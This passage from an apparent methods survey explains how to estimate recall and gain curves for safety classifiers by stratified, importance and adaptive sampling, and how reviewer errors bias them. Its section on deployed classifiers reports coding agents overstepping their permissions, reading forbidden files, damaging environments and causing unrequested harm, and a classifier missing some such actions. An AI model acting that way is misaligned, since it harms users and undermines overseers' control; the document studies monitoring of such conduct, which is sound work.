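Using more bands doesn't always help either. HelpSteer3 has four kinds of task, so ten bands per task make 40 strata. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of those strata got only two labels each, and five bands per task gave a lower error than ten.

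Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, rely on predictions much more heavily. They use automatic ratings to learn a numerical profile of every AI model and every prompt, then use a small set of human labels to fit human preferences to those profiles. On benchmarks for text and images, as little as 10% of the human labels was enough to recover the rankings of models within categories of prompts. They calculate their main intervals as if the learned profiles were exact, though they also describe a bootstrap that allows for errors in them. Unlike a weighted estimate from a random sample, such intervals depend on the statistical model being right, which matters when the items include a kind of harm that no automatic rater detects.

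### Allocation by the judge's confidence

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of the labels in each stratum, which nobody knows before the review. Liu and colleagues estimated it from the scores. On AttributedQA, they estimated the variance in a stratum with average score s as s(1 − s), so a stratum with scores near 0 or 1 gets few labels.

This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The system with the largest reduction had five low-scored bands in which every answer had the same human label. Extra labels there could not reduce the error, and the rule moved them to bands with mixed labels. For the system with the largest increase, the scores in the top band were almost exactly 1, but people had approved only 77% of its answers. The rule cut that band from 25 labels to five, which made its contribution to the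 variance more than six times as large.

Liu and colleagues then changed the judges' confidence without changing the bands. Making the probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 comparisons. Making them less extreme lowered the error in 20 and moved the allocation closer to equal rates in 25. This also changed how well the probabilities matched the human labels, so Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

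A safety team faces this problem at the bottom of its ranking. Suppose A gives the low stratum an average probability of harm of one in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 300. Neyman's rule for prevalence assigns 678 of 1,000 reviews to that stratum with the correct rates, but about 270 with A's figure. A minimum review rate protects against this kind of overconfidence.

### Pilots and reused labels

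A team can also label a pilot sample first and use the results to decide how to allocate the rest of its labels. Liu and colleagues used a fifth of their labels for the pilot. On AttributedQA, with 250 labels, that meant five answers from each of the ten bands. Bands where the gap between the human label and the score varied widely then got more of the remaining 200 labels.

Averaging pilot and later labels together in each band gives a biased estimate, because the pilot labels influence their own weight. Suppose people would approve 80% of the answers in a band. In about a third of pilots of five answers, all five would be approved. The labels then seem to vary little, so the rule assigns few more to the band, and the all-approved pilot keeps a large weight in the average. When the pilot includes a rejected answer, the rule assigns more labels, which reduce the rejection's weight. The estimate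 is therefore too high on average. In the replays, this bias was as large as 1.8 percentage points.

Ordinary 95% intervals around these estimates contained the true average only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. To find out why, Liu and colleagues first corrected the intervals' widths by replacing each estimated standard error with the correct one, which raised coverage to between 87% and 95%. When they also removed the bias, which had shifted the intervals' centres, coverage rose to about 95% for every system.

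An unbiased way of combining the same labels didn't solve the problem. Its intervals still covered the true average only 85% to 93% of the time. The variance estimates were right on average, but only because occasional very large values offset the many low ones. The median estimate was between 55% and 75% of the true variance. Rare harm has the same effect in a more extreme form, since most small samples from a low-scored stratum show little or no variation.

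The simplest unbiased estimate counts the pilot items as known and uses only the later labels to estimate the rest of each band. It stays unbiased whatever the pilot shows, but it uses the pilot labels inefficiently. If every band has the same sampling rate, N is the number of items, L the total number of labels and P the number in the pilot, the mean squared error rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1-P/N}{1-P/L}=\frac{1-50/1{,}000}{1-50/250}\approx 1.19$$

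The pilots were rarely worth the labels they used. For all 19 systems, allocating the later labels from the automatic scores alone gave a lower error than learning the allocation from the pilot. Averaging the two allocations gave a lower error than the scores alone for 17 systems, with a median reduction of about 7%, but the intervals had only 88% to 94% coverage. On the preference collections, averaging helped in only one of eight comparisons.

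A pilot would be even less informative about rare harm. If one low-scored output in 300 is harmful, a pilot of 200 such outputs will include no harmful ones about half the time, and an allocation based on it would give too few reviews to the stratum that needs the most. Fixing the number of reviews per stratum in advance is safer. If a team does adapt its allocation, it should use an estimate that remains valid and test the interval on old data with a similar rate of harm.

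### Choosing the best of 19 systems

Liu and colleagues also tested whether better estimates of the individual systems led to better choices between them. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's confidence lowered the estimation error for most of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often than equal rates did, in 97.2% of replays compared with 99.1%. With 100 labels, the figures were 85.8% and 89.9%.

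The best system was one of those for which the judge was overconfident. People approved 71.4% of its answers, compared with 65.5% for the second-place system and 63.3% for the third. Confidence-based allocation raised the mean squared error of the best system's estimate by 51% and lowered the errors for the other two by 5% and 2%. Every comparison that decides first place uses the best system's estimate, so the increase in its error outweighed the improvements for other systems.

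The main cause was different among the other systems, where confidence-based allocation gave each system its own pattern of sampling rates. All the systems answered the same questions, and Liu and colleagues drew the questions in a shared random order, so two systems often had labels for the same ones. A sample with unusually hard questions lowered both estimates, and much of that error cancelled out in the difference between them. Different sampling rates weakened this cancellation, which accounted for about 80% of the rise in error across all pairs of systems. With equal rates and 250 labels, sharing questions instead of drawing them separately for each system raised the proportion of replays that found the winner from 98.0% to 99.1%.

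Two safety classifiers, A and B, share even more, because they score the same outputs and each verdict can be used for both. But a review plan designed to estimate A's gain can still give a poor estimate of the difference in gain between A and B. The team should choose its sampling rates for the comparison that will decide which classifier it deploys.

Which adaptive method looks best also depends on the aim. Averaging the pilot's allocation with the score-based one picked the right winner in 99.4% of replays. Its intervals were unreliable, so it would be reasonable for choosing a system but not for reporting how good that system is.

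### Stratified importance sampling

A team can combine strata with individual sampling probabilities. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) gives each stratum a number of draws proportional to its size. Within a stratum, items that the classifier is more likely to have got wrong are more likely to be drawn, and weights correct for the unequal chances. The method estimates the classifier's error rate, which is an average.

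Their first theorem compares this design with importance sampling from the whole pool. Strata remove the error that arises when chance sends too many draws to one part of the pool. But fixing the draws in proportion to stratum size also prevents the design from taking more draws from strata where errors are common. The combined design is better when the benefit of stratifying is larger than the loss from fixing the draws.

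The condition printed in the paper doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that the average weighted error in each stratum equals the stratum's error rate. That is true only if importance sampling already draws from every stratum in proportion to its size. The correct difference in variance, importance sampling minus the combined design, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_j w_j\Big(\frac{w_j}{r_j}-1\Big)T_j+\mathrm{Var}_{J\sim r}\!\Big(\frac{w_J\,e_J}{r_J}\Big)\right]$$

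Here n is the number of draws, w_j is the stratum's share of the pool, r_j is its share of the draws under importance sampling, e_j is its error rate and T_j is the variance of one weighted draw within it. The last term is the variance over a stratum J picked with probability r_J. Suppose two strata are the same size, with error rates of 20% in the first and zero in the second, and importance sampling makes 90% of its draws from the first. If every item within a stratum is equally likely to be drawn, the variance is 0.046/n for importance sampling and 0.080/n for the combined design. The printed condition would still favour the combined design.

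The second theorem shows that the combined design is better than ordinary stratified sampling if the unequal chances of selection lower the average within-stratum variance, weighted by stratum size. The variance may still rise in some strata.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro replayed the designs on six data sets. The table shows how many times lower the mean squared error was than with simple random sampling:

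| Data set | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
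| Company data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination helped most with small budgets. On a smaller set of handwritten digits, it did slightly better than importance sampling with 40 labels (2.5 against 2.3) but clearly worse with 80 (2.2 against 3.4). The narrow losses in the table, for the photographs with 750 labels and the company data with 2,500, are well within the margin of error. The rows show representative settings from a larger grid of strata and sampling probabilities. A team that had to choose its settings without seeing the labels might do worse.

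The company data are the closest match to a safety team's problem. They cover 342,035 cases from a deployed classifier, which got about 1,500 (0.44%) wrong. A random sample of 500 would include about two errors. Each stratum held the cases with the same classifier version and prediction, and 500 labels from the combined design were as informative as about 3,200 random ones.

An error rate counts both harmful items that the classifier missed and harmless ones that it flagged, but only the first kind counts as a missed positive in a gain. A score that predicts false alarms well may predict misses poorly. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also compared squared errors rather than the coverage of intervals, so the savings in labels don't show that a normal interval would be reliable with so few errors in the sample.

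### Sampling that adapts as labels arrive

Recall needs far more random labels than accuracy does. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed for a standard error of h is about

$$n\approx\frac{G(1-G)}{h^2\,\pi}$$

where π is the share of positives. For a gain of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.05, this is about 5,800 labels when 1.25% of items are harmful, as in the pool of 100,000. When one item in a million is harmful, it is about 73 million. The formula for accuracy has no π in the denominator, so accuracy remains affordable to estimate when positives are rare.

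Their alternative changes the sampling probabilities as labels arrive:

1. Start with probabilities based on the classifiers' scores.
2. Draw a small batch, buy its labels, and store each item's weight with its label.
3. Use the labels to update a model of which items are positive.
4. Calculate new probabilities that would minimise the variance if the model were right, and repeat from step 2.

An item's weight depends on its probability of selection at the time it was drawn, before anyone knew its label. This avoids the bias from reused pilot labels, whose weight in the average depended on the labels themselves. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that their estimates converge to the true values and have approximately normal errors in large samples.

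Unlike most work on adaptive sampling, their method can directly target a whole precision-recall curve. It represents the curve as the weighted counts of flagged items and of flagged positives at a grid of thresholds, together with the total number of positives. If a team sets the thresholds at the pool's cut-offs for depths such as 0.01 and 0.10, the recall at those thresholds is the gain curve. The theory also gives the covariance between points, which a sup-t band requires.

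In their tests, adaptive importance sampling did as well as or better than four alternatives in all but one of seven cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's replays suggest when it is worth using. On the MNIST digits, it cut the error to about a tenth of that from random sampling with 100 labels, and to about a thirteenth with 1,400. The combined design cut it to about a ninth in both cases. Adaptive importance sampling did worse than the combined design on the breast cancer data, which has only 285 cases, seven of them errors, so it could learn very little from the labels.

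Liu and colleagues also tested methods that select individual items by the judge's uncertainty. One had a lower error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but it was better than equal-rate sampling within score bands for only four. Another was better than sampling within score bands for seven. Reported savings in labels therefore depend heavily on the baseline, and a team that already stratifies by score should expect much smaller savings than one that samples uniformly. The first method controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over budget in about 48% of runs.

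Active testing, a related method, picks items one at a time, favours those that a model predicts will affect the estimate most, and reweights the results. On AttributedQA, using it within score bands sampled at equal rates changed the error by between a 5% reduction and a 1% increase. These results are for averages of fairly common labels. The MNIST and company data suggest that the choice of items matters more when positives are very rare.

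### Recall at a central bank

Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) studied recall under stratified sampling at the Reserve Bank of Australia, whose staff have interviewed businesses about 22,000 times since 2001. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, they used a language model to find the paragraphs in the interview notes that discuss wages. The model scored only about 7% of paragraphs above 0.9, so a random sample of 600 would include about 42 of these.

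To test a better design, they simulated 400,000 paragraphs with a similar distribution of scores. They generated the true labels from rates estimated by spot checks, so this was not a replay. They then sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands, and repeated this 1,000 times. Random and stratified samples both gave the true recall of 0.950 on average, but stratifying cut the spread of the estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The paper calls these figures variances, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, because a recall of 0.95 estimated from 42 positive paragraphs has a standard deviation of 0.034. If so, a random sample would need nearly six times as many labels to be as precise as a stratified one.

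The design works well here because the lowest band contains about 70% of the paragraphs but hardly any about wages. A wages paragraph found in that band would stand for about 4,700 others and lower the estimated recall by more than 0.1. The small spread means this almost never happened in the simulation. But in the pool of 100,000 outputs, where one low-scored output in 300 is harmful, sampling equal numbers from every band would leave most of the uncertainty.

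Gray and colleagues' appendix also gives a formula that computes F1, a measure combining precision and recall, separately in each band and averages the results, weighting each band by its size. A safety team shouldn't compute gain this way. At depth 0.10 the result would always be 0.10, because the gain is 1 within the top tenth of the pool and 0 within the rest. The team has to add up the weighted counts over all bands before dividing.

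### Search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have replayed sampling plans on whole rankings. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) collects ranked lists of documents from many search systems and pays people to judge whether the documents near the top are relevant. The eighth conference collected 86,830 judgments for 129 lists and 50 queries, or about 1,737 per query. In *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation*, Aslam and Pavlu hid most of these judgments and tried to estimate each system's average precision from the rest. Average precision is the mean of the precision at the rank of each relevant document, so it depends on the order of the whole list, as a gain curve does.

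Their plan gives documents near the top of many lists a higher chance of selection and weights each judgment by its inclusion probability. They compared it with pooling only the top few documents from every list, so that all others count as irrelevant:

| Judgments per query | Typical error, pooling | Typical error, sampling | Agreement with full ranking, pooling | Agreement with full ranking, sampling |
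|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.057 | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The errors are for average precision over all 50 queries, and agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings of the systems are identical. With nearly seven times as many judgments, the error fell by two thirds under sampling but by only a sixth under pooling. Pooling's error is mostly bias, because pooling still counts every unjudged document as irrelevant.

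Aslam and Pavlu also compared pairs of systems. Of the pairs that differed significantly under the full judgments, 83% still did with 29 sampled judgments per query and 95% with 200. About 1% to 2% of the other pairs differed significantly with the sampled judgments. At 200 judgments, the estimates were as accurate for systems whose lists had not influenced the sample as for those whose lists had. This is encouraging for a team that wants to use old verdicts to evaluate a new classifier.

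These figures are averages over 50 queries, and averaging 50 independent errors makes the error about seven times smaller. A safety team's pool of outputs is like a single query, so the team can't expect such good results from so few labels. For one typical system, the error on individual queries was about 0.20 with 29 judgments and 0.07 with 200.

The "full" judgments are also incomplete. People judged only documents that some participating system had ranked in its top 100, and the replay treats the rest as irrelevant. This may matter little for average precision, but it matters more for a gain curve because the denominator leaves out relevant documents that no system found, which makes every system's recall look higher than it is.

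Aslam and Pavlu added documents that people had judged for other reasons and gave each an inclusion probability of 1. Adding about 50 such judgments per query to 71 sampled ones lowered the error from 0.029 to 0.016. A safety team could do the same with harmful outputs it learns about outside the sample, such as those that users report. Suppose reports reveal 100 of the 300 harmful outputs in the low stratum. The team counts those 100 once each and uses the sample only to estimate the other 200, which lowers the standard error of the stratum's count from about 300 to about 245. The estimate stays unbiased even though users report mostly harmful outputs, as long as the reports don't depend on which outputs reviewers sampled.

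### Legal document review

Lawyers who must hand over the documents relevant to a lawsuit often have software rank a collection, then review it from the top. The share of relevant documents they have found so far, called recall, is a point on a gain curve. They have to decide when recall is high enough to stop, so studies of legal review focus more on recall at the stopping point than on the rest of the curve.

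*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have greatly exaggerated how accurately a sample can measure recall. They often quote a margin of error that applies to a proportion of the whole collection, not to recall. A random sample of 2,400 documents estimates such a proportion to within two percentage points. But if 1% of the documents are relevant, the sample contains only about 24 relevant ones, and an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of about 16 points. Webber found that intervals for recall based on the normal approximation often have poor coverage, so even a correctly calculated margin can be too narrow.

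The same article criticises testing only the ranking software. Lawyers often use keywords to discard documents before the software sees them, and relevant documents lost at that stage also lower recall. If keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents and the software then finds 80% of those, overall recall is 56%. A safety system with a fast first stage and a slower second one has the same weakness. Reviewers need to sample from all traffic, including items the first stage didn't flag, or the team will measure only the second stage's gain.

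Other researchers have tried to decide when to stop reviewing without a separate random sample. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies to relevant documents a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen from how many they have seen only once or twice. It tests two rules, one that stops when the estimated recall reaches the target and one that waits until a 95% interval supports stopping. In extensive simulations, one version of the first rule outperformed other estimator-based methods on recall and work saved. The second, more cautious rule reached similar recall to earlier methods with less reviewing.

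For harmful outputs, repeated sightings give information about items that were likely to turn up but didn't, and almost none about a kind of attack that is near the bottom of every ranking. A random sample of low-scored outputs can include such attacks, because their chance of review doesn't depend on any model detecting them.

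## Evidence from deployed classifiers and their reviewers

Companies that run classifiers on live traffic already draw random samples for review, mostly to estimate how common harm is or how many flags are correct. Their experience tests the sampling designs in daily use, where reviewers make mistakes and traffic changes while they work. Simulations and replays mostly leave out these difficulties.

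### Early practice at Microsoft and Google

In *Online Stratified Sampling*, Bennett and Carvalho (2010) of Microsoft measured the precision, but not the recall, of classifiers that ran on web-scale collections. Their algorithm adjusts each stratum's share of the labels as verdicts arrive, and on average it needed about 20% fewer labels to reach an interval of the same width.

Google wanted to know how common rule-breaking videos were on YouTube, including those that no classifier had caught. A team needs about 100 harmful videos in its sample to keep the relative error within 20%, but for rarely broken rules a uniform sample often contained none. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, by Google's Yi Liu (2019), describes the company's solution. Every video had some chance of review, and that chance rose with the square root of the estimated harm rate at its score. Sampling by score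 more than tripled the number of harmful videos in the sample and narrowed the intervals around the estimates by more than 30%.

Liu also simulated intervals on five strata that resembled YouTube's. Normal intervals had poor coverage until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. Intervals based on a beta prior of 0.5, the prior Webber used for legal searches, also contained the true value too rarely in small samples, because the prior adds harm to strata that contain almost none. On a gain curve, that added harm would make the classifier look worse than it is. A stratified version of the Wilson interval, which adds an amount that depends on the width of the overall interval, suited YouTube's problem, though it was slightly too wide.

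Late verdicts are a problem in practice, but simulations rarely include them. If reviewers start with the highest-scored outputs, most of the missing verdicts are for low-scored ones. Suppose reviewers have finished only 200 of the 300 outputs drawn from the low stratum. Each of the 200 should then count for 450 outputs instead of 300. This fix works only if, among outputs with similar scores, harmful ones don't take longer to review. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

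### Who reviewed what in 2025 and 2026

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-phase sample that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, draws every day. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a classifier's risk score. Items without a score get a typical one, so everything people viewed that day can enter the sample. The sample contains 10,000 to 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. A language model labels them, and people check a random subset. The samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest's 95% intervals normally cover only sampling error, not the language model's mistakes.

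Slingshot AI reviewed 20,000 random conversations with its mental-health chatbot, all from users who had agreed to share data (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the chatbot's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases, and in three of them the user had received no crisis resources.

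That review couldn't reveal cases that both the model and the classifier had missed, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing any automatic labels. Six showed signs of risk, and the model had flagged all six among the 11 it flagged in the sample. These counts estimate one point on the model's gain curve, with a gain of 1 (exact 95% interval 0.54 to 1) at a depth of about 0.018.

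In all six cases the user had received crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues estimated that the system failed to provide them in at most 0.50% of all conversations, which allows for 100 failures in the 20,000. Among conversations with signs of risk, six successes out of six are still compatible with a failure rate of 46%.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) devoted far more reviews to unflagged items. A language model had labelled conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a validator had flagged the labels most likely to be wrong. Of the 122,883 conversations the validator didn't flag, people reviewed a random 4,800 that the model had called non-toxic and 200 that it had called toxic. They found four errors in the first group and seven in the second. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the unflagged conversations gives an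 error rate of 0.105%, less than half the unweighted rate of 0.22% (11 in 5,000). The four toxic conversations that the model missed in the sample imply about 100 among all the unflagged conversations, with an exact 95% interval from roughly 28 to 260.

Evidence on unsafe agent actions is weaker because few tests give allowed actions a known chance of review. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary tool calls in its test and missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. Those cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone discovered it later, so they exclude any action that nobody noticed. Anthropic gives no interval for the miss rate, but even if the 52 cases were a random sample, it would run from about 8% to 30%. File reads and edits inside a project also skip the classifier. To draw a gain curve for all of an agent's actions, a team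 would have to rank these unscored actions last and review some of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval of actions with approval by a classifier, using sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Unflagged sessions had no chance of review, so neither figure is a rate for all sessions. If the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily when the classifier is on, that alone would lower the second figure.

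*Owner-Harm* (2026) examined the disagreements between two systems, where verdicts matter most for a comparison. Its classifier, Nous, ran silently beside an existing set of rules on 30,204 calls by AI agents. They disagreed on 161 calls, all of which the rules allowed and Nous would have blocked. The system's developer judged 157 of these blocks correct and the other four mistaken. However, the comparison was not at equal depth, because Nous flagged more calls than the rules did.

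OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It gives no interval or sampling plan, and warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, but these came from serious mental-health situations, not a random sample of traffic.

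Other tests use labelled collections instead of live traffic. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, which is close to a depth of 0.05 when harm is rare. Its own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%, although the two had nearly the same F1 score. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a commercial safety classifier, found no false alarms in three categories with 115 to 118 harmless English texts each. With so few texts, the true false positive rate could still be 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of traffic were harmful, only one flag in five would be correct.

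### False cases and missed cases

Every estimate so far treats the reviewers' verdicts as correct. Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful output in the pool of 100,000 but also call 0.5% of harmless outputs harmful. If they reviewed the whole pool, they would report about 490 false cases, about 450 of them in the low stratum because most harmless outputs are there. A's estimated G(0.10) would fall from 0.76 to about 0.57. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not correct the error.

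Missed harm matters less if reviewers miss the same share above and below the cut-off. If they recognise 90% of harmful outputs in both groups, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion and the gain doesn't change. The measured gain is too high if low-scored harm is also harder for people to see. If reviewers recognised 95% above the cut-off and 60% below, G(0.10) would appear to be 0.83.

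Tired reviewers could produce that pattern. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and changed one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were approving actions in the middle of other work, so dedicated reviewers should do better. But reviewers who work from the highest score to the lowest risk missing the most harm among the low-scoring items, where each missed case has the largest weight. Shuffling the items prevents the misses from concentrating there.

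### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction for such errors in 1978, for diseases measured with an imperfect test. Let ρ be the share of harmful items that reviewers recognise and f the share of harmless items that they wrongly call harmful. If the true harm rate is π, the rate they report is ρπ + f(1 − π). Solving for π gives

$$\pi=\frac{\pi_{\text{reported}}-f}{\rho-f}$$

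Applied to both parts of a gain, with the same error rates above and below the cut-off, the correction becomes

$$\hat G_{\text{corrected}}(r)=\frac{\hat A_r-f\,rN}{\hat Y-f\,N}$$

The factor ρ − f cancels, so the team must know f but not ρ. In the example, the reported counts are 995 above the cut-off and 1,744 in total. Subtracting 50 from the first and 500 from the second gives 945/1,244, or 0.76.

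It is hard to measure f precisely enough. In the example, an error of 0.001 in f changes the corrected gain by about 0.05. If experts recheck 1,000 harmless outputs to estimate f, the uncertainty about f alone gives G(0.10) a standard error of about 0.12. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 5,600 harmless outputs. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for prevalence, and plan their validation around the number of harmless items. They calculate that when 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all reported violations false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once f exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate.

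Correcting with a single value of f for the whole pool can make the gain less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 4% of harmless outputs harmful in the top 10% of the pool, where many are borderline, but only 0.1% in the low stratum. The uncorrected gain is 0.77, which is nearly right by coincidence. Using the pool's average f of 0.46% in the formula gives an impossible gain of 1.02. The team should estimate f and ρ separately above and below the cut-off and correct each count before dividing.

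Estimating a gain curve from a sample requires checks in every part of the pool. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three language models to sort security incidents into categories, then corrected the counts for the models' errors. The precision of the models' labels ranged from 13% to 93% across categories. But all 323 dedicated precision checks came from one of the two groups of incidents, so they had to assume that all precision values were equally likely for the other group.

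The reported rate also limits how large f can be, because it includes false positives. In the GitHub study, reviewers called four conversations toxic out of 4,800 that the model had not. Apart from sampling error, the reviewers' false positive rate on those conversations can't be much above 0.08%, but a rate that small would be enough to explain all four cases.

### Second reviews of low-scored positives

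A second review is usually the remedy that takes less work. Reviewers with a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 2.5 of the 300 outputs from the low stratum as harmful, so an expert could recheck all of those flagged within minutes. If a second reviewer errs independently at the same rate and both must agree, the expected number of false positives in the whole low stratum falls from about 450 to two. G(0.10) is then about 0.77.

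The weak point is the assumption that the two reviewers make mistakes independently, since an output that misleads one person may mislead another. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 224 false cases remain and the gain is 0.66. It helps to have an expert decide from the written policy, without knowing the first verdict.

In two tests on items with labels settled by experts, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points compared with a single reviewer. A single reviewer's false positive rate was therefore at least 1.9% in the first test, nearly four times the rate in the example. The rate would be lower in ordinary traffic if the test items were harder than usual. When Pinterest's figures jump, experts recheck the positives that influence the estimate most.

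Rechecking only positives can't recover harm that the first reviewer missed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a language model extracted apparent failures from 20,574 coding sessions, and a second pass by a model rejected 46% of those failures. People checked only 30 sessions for failures that the first pass had missed. A second review of positives also slightly lowers recall in the stratum that gets it. If each reviewer recognises 90% of harm and the low stratum needs two votes while the others need one, G(0.10) rises from 0.76 to 0.78 even with no false positives. This error is small compared with the benefit of removing hundreds of false cases.

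### Agreement between reviewers

Studies of AI safety data often report how well reviewers agree, either as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), for example, two people judged whether coding agents had warned their users about malicious content.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* | Toxicity of 500 conversations | Kappa 0.978 |
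| *Beyond the Payload* | Warnings in 192 agent runs | Kappa 0.86 |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 343 conversations | 97% |
| OpenAI | Whether responses in serious mental-health conversations were desirable | 71–77% |

High percentage agreement between reviewers is weak evidence when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers recognise all the harm in the low stratum and independently call 0.5% of harmless outputs harmful. They agree on 99% of outputs, but 60% of each reviewer's positives are false. Kappa is a better indicator of the problem because it is only 0.40. A team should therefore measure agreement among low-scored outputs, especially on the positives. Agreement in the high stratum, where half the outputs are harmful, is little guide to f in the low stratum.

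### When errors bias a comparison

At equal depth, A and B have the same number of discordant outputs on each side. If reviewers' error rates are the same on both sides, the expected number of false cases is nearly equal and mostly cancels:

$$H_A^{\text{reported}}-H_B^{\text{reported}}=(\rho-f)\,(H_A-H_B)$$

The better classifier therefore stays ahead on average as long as ρ is larger than f, but its lead shrinks because false cases inflate the total. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, B's lead at depth 0.01 falls from 0.024 to 0.017, though the underlying difference of 30 harmful outputs barely changes.

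The cancellation fails if reviewers treat the two sides differently. Suppose they can see A's score and tend to trust it. On A's side, they call 10% of the harmless outputs harmful, which raises A's count from 90 to 111. On B's side, where A's scores are lower, they dismiss 10% of the harmful outputs, which lowers B's count from 120 to 108. A then appears to have found three more harmful outputs than B, when B actually found 30 more. Reviewing every discordant output doesn't remove this error, because sampling didn't cause it.

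Hiding the scores from reviewers removes this cause. The developer who reviewed Nous's decisions knew what they were, and *Owner-Harm* warns that this may have biased the verdicts. The clinicians who read Slingshot's random 600 conversations saw no automatic verdicts. In Lambros and Wilson's compromise, the reviewer recorded a verdict from the text alone, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. Keeping the first verdict lets a team measure how often the votes changed the reviewer's mind and which models the changes favoured.

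Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's false positives are rarely innocent material and mostly lie close to the policy line. If A ranks more borderline outputs near the top than B does, it will collect more false cases, even if reviewers can't see the scores and know nothing about either classifier. The safest remedy is to recheck all discordant positives on both sides.

### AI models as first reviewers

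Language models make much larger samples affordable. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The review then has three steps instead of two: the classifier scores every item, a language model labels a large random sample, and people label a smaller random part of that sample. The human labels provide the error rates needed to correct for the language model's mistakes, and every item in the large sample must have a known chance of human review.

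The AI verdicts are more reliable on some questions than on others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) had three people label each of 200 coding-agent runs and compared their majority verdict with the verdicts of three language models. The models agreed closely with people on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't or damaged its environment. They agreed less on whether it had followed instructions, a judgment that requires tracking its actions through a long log. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), a second AI annotator agreed with the first on only 11 of 16 episodes in a pilot.

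An AI reviewer's labels can also give the correct number of harmful items but the wrong gain. In *Beyond the Payload*, the model and the people each found 20 warnings in 192 runs, but only because the model's three false positives offset its three misses. Suppose a classifier flagged 16 of 20 harmful items, and an AI reviewer missed three of those 16 and wrongly labelled three items below the cut-off as harmful. The total would still be 20, but the measured gain would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

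The choice of AI reviewer matters too. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the recall of individual models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to four above it. In a comparison of classifiers, the main danger is an AI reviewer that misses the same kinds of harm as one of them. If both A and the AI reviewer fail to recognise 40 of the 120 harmful outputs that only B flags, B's count drops to 80 and A appears to lead by ten. This risk is greatest when the reviewer and one classifier belong to the same model family or were trained on the same data. People should check a random sample of the AI reviewer's verdicts on the outputs that only A flags and on those that only B flags, including outputs the reviewer judged harmless.

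### Many outputs from one user or run

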